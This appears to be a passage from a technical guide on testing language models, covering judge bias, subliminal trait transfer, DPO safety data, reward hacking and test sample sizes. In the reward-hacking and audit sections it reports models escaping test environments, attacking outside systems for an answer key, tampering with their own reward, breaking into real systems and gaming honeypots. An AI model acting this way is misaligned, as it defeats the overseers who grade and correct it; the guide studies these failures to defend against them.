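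Using a judge from an unrelated family is the obvious remedy, but developers often don't know what a model was trained on. Li and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4's verdicts on answers from related models. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced GPT-4's bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Warning the judge about the bias did not reduce it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering AI-written data for bad content may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In the setup that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a teacher model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on those numbers sometimes starts answers with "Purrfect!" and names the cat as its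 favourite animal.

The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The paper also describes several mechanisms that other researchers have proposed. One is that the trait changes which number the teacher would write at a few rare positions. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect. Another is that a concept becomes tied to particular tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.

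Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The LoRA paper attributes it to LoRA training. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another group also found the effect only with LoRA but considers LoRA part of the mechanism. The same paper trained a series of models, each on data from the one before, and found that when the first student acquired the trait, it faded only slowly in later ones. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it matters to developers on small budgets, who are likely to use LoRA because it is cheap.

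Reading the data won't reveal the problem, because the numbers look ordinary. The developer has to test the trained model, ideally against a copy trained on data from a teacher without the trait. The test should also cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher told to like emerald can also make a student more likely to name related colours, which a test for emerald alone would miss.

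Using a teacher with a different base model should prevent this kind of transfer, though the student can still imitate the teacher's style. Self-generated data can't avoid the transfer because the teacher and student are versions of the same model. Developers who use such data should therefore audit the model before it generates any, and discard data from any version later found to be faulty.

### Answers from several models

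For safety training, self-generated answers can still be the better choice. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of seven to eight billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only the source of the answers. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives the share of requests that produced a fully harmful reply, averaged over the six models.

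| Preferred and rejected answers | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Both from the model itself, picked by a reward model | 14% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models, picked by a reward model | 22% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% |
| Both from a pool of six small models, picked by a reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o preferred to the model itself | 54% |
| Larger open model preferred to the model itself | 55% |
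| Human-chosen answer preferred to the model's own | 57% |

The gap between the top row and the bottom three is far too large to be due to chance. But the bottom three also had no reward model, which could explain some of the gap. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the difference there is only eight points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that if GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, a model can satisfy DPO by learning to tell GPT-4o's style from its own, without learning what makes a reply safe. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. Matching the answers' length and relevance to the prompt and cleaning up their formatting did not help, so this shortcut must depend on subtler features.

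These results fit Curci and colleagues' finding that an answer's style can predict its label when two fixed models write the answers. They are also a reason for caution about label-free pairs, which worked well for mathematics and chat but hardly changed Olmo 3's safety score. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 0.63 on five benchmarks, whichever source the answers came from.

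An early warning sign is a DPO loss that falls almost to zero within the first few training steps, as it did with GPT-4o's answers. With self-generated answers, it fell slowly. Before training, a developer can also fit a simple classifier to the pairs. Safety was best when the classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones only moderately well. Pairs that it could barely separate worked less well too, perhaps because their labels carried little information about safety.

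### Rewards that teach a model to cheat

RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including ways of fooling the grader. The overoptimization curves show how this lowers answer quality, but it can also change how the model behaves in other settings. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. One plausible explanation is that many different cheats all train the model to get the reward by any available means.

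A larger experiment in 2026 supports this. Researchers used RL to train a large model on 80 realistic environments that they knew it could exploit. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems to find an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model still behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary audits gave little sign of a problem.

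This evidence comes mainly from tasks with automatic graders. It is less clear whether milder tricks, such as writing longer answers to get a higher score from a reward model, spread in the same way.

The cheapest protection is to look for loopholes before RL begins, for example by having people or AI agents try to cheat on each task. During training, someone should read a sample of the answers, especially when the reward jumps suddenly. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is acceptable in that task. If the model then takes the shortcut, it is less likely to learn that breaking rules is rewarded.

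None of these checks is fully reliable. In 2026, during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems that they had been told were simulated. Anthropic later said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a task that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model stops or breaks them.

### A checking procedure

Four checks cover most of these faults:

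1. Compare the new model with the old one using human labels kept out of training.
2. Repeat the comparison on many more prompts with an LLM judge from another model family.
3. Audit the model in situations unlike its training data.
4. Run all three again after any later training.

For the first check, the developer should set aside whole prompts, so that no test prompt appears in the training set. The raters should be different from the people who labelled the training data, because a model can learn one group's habits. They should also have more time and better tools, since Wen and colleagues' raters made many of their mistakes under time pressure.

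An LLM judge can cover far more prompts than people can, but its win rates have to be corrected using human labels. Suppose the judge gives the new model a 60% win rate on 5,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, judged by both the LLM and people, the LLM gives the model 62% and people give it 55%. The LLM overestimates the win rate by seven points, so the corrected win rate on the 5,000 prompts is 53%.

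This correction makes the estimate more precise only if the judge usually agrees with people. If the judge and people disagree on 25% of the 400 prompts, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of about five points, the same as using the 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on 10%, with a smaller gap between their win rates, the margin falls to about three points. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with the two researchers on 72% and 76% of helpfulness comparisons, so thousands of its verdicts would have added almost nothing to the precision of this simple correction. (A correction that gives the judge less weight does somewhat better.)

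### How many tests are enough

For a win rate p measured on n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Comparisons | Margin of error near 50% | Cost at 36 cents | Cost at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | $18 | $65 |
| 100 | ±10 points | $36 | $130 |
| 400 | ±5 points | $144 | $520 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | $360 | $1,300 |
| 2,400 | ±2 points | $864 | $3,120 |

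A model that wins 28 of 50 comparisons has a win rate of 56%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Fifty comparisons are enough to detect a severe drop in quality, but too few to confirm a modest improvement.

Safety failures are rarer, and comparing rare events takes larger samples. To tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

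The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |

At an illustrative 50 cents a run, telling 1% from 3% costs $765 for the two models together.

A test with no failures is also easy to misread. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 runs without a failure. A clean result in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a 1% failure rate, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n runs allows a rate of up to 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

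These numbers hold only if the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, then 765 runs, with ten per scenario, carry only as much information as 765 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 207, independent runs. Adding a new scenario therefore gives more information than repeating an old one.

Accurate grading matters as much as sample size. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches nine of those failures but also flags 2% of the good runs. The judge will report about 29 failures, of which about 20 are false alarms, so a person should read every flagged run. Crude automatic checks can be much less accurate. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a keyword check counted 89% of a Mistral model's replies as successful attacks, whereas GPT-4o judged only 3% to be fully harmful.

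### Tests unlike the training data

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent scored well in training without learning the intended goal. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviours earn the same score on any number of levels like those in training, but one level with the coin somewhere else would tell them apart.

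Training on scenarios like the test taught Claude models to pass honeypots without making them equally reliable elsewhere. To find useful test cases, a developer can write down the intended rule and the most likely shortcut, then look for situations where they lead to different actions. Questions where the user is wrong test for sycophancy, and tasks with a visible score but no honest way to earn it test for cheating.

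Chen and colleagues used several safeguards when they had AI agents search for ways to repair models. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests of a failure, but never the questions. An operating-system barrier hid a further test from them entirely. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a repair that made no progress on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others.

Among the leading repairs, they chose the one that did best on the hidden test, which biased its score upwards. Their final evidence came from Petri, an automated audit that had not been used to select the methods. In Petri, a model holds multi-turn conversations to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic describes even these audits as only proxies for misalignment in real use.

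Their check on general ability was more lenient. A repair failed only if the whole margin of error around the new model's score was below the old model's score. On a 200-question test with scores near 70%, a drop of six points would pass. Catching smaller losses requires more questions.

As AI systems take over more of this testing, the results may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that if training or review removes the mistakes people notice, the remaining ones are those people tend to miss, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

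Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make errors unlike human ones and may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. Systems with shared weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each missed 10% of failures, all three would miss the same failure only 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if their errors were identical. Three judges from one model family are therefore a poor substitute for a small sample that experts check without a time limit.

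### Testing again after later training

A good result applies only to the version of the model the developer tested. In the dispatcher experiment, a few conflicting examples undid most of the documents' effect, although the model's answers to direct questions still endorsed the charter. A retest therefore has to measure the model's behavior as well as its answers to questions about its values.

The 2,000 test labels in the $20,000 plan are enough for five rounds of 400 comparisons. It makes sense to divide the test prompts between the rounds in advance, because a developer who keeps adjusting the model to pass the same prompts gradually turns them into training data. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so a developer should repeat a failed test on fresh prompts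 before paying to retrain the model.
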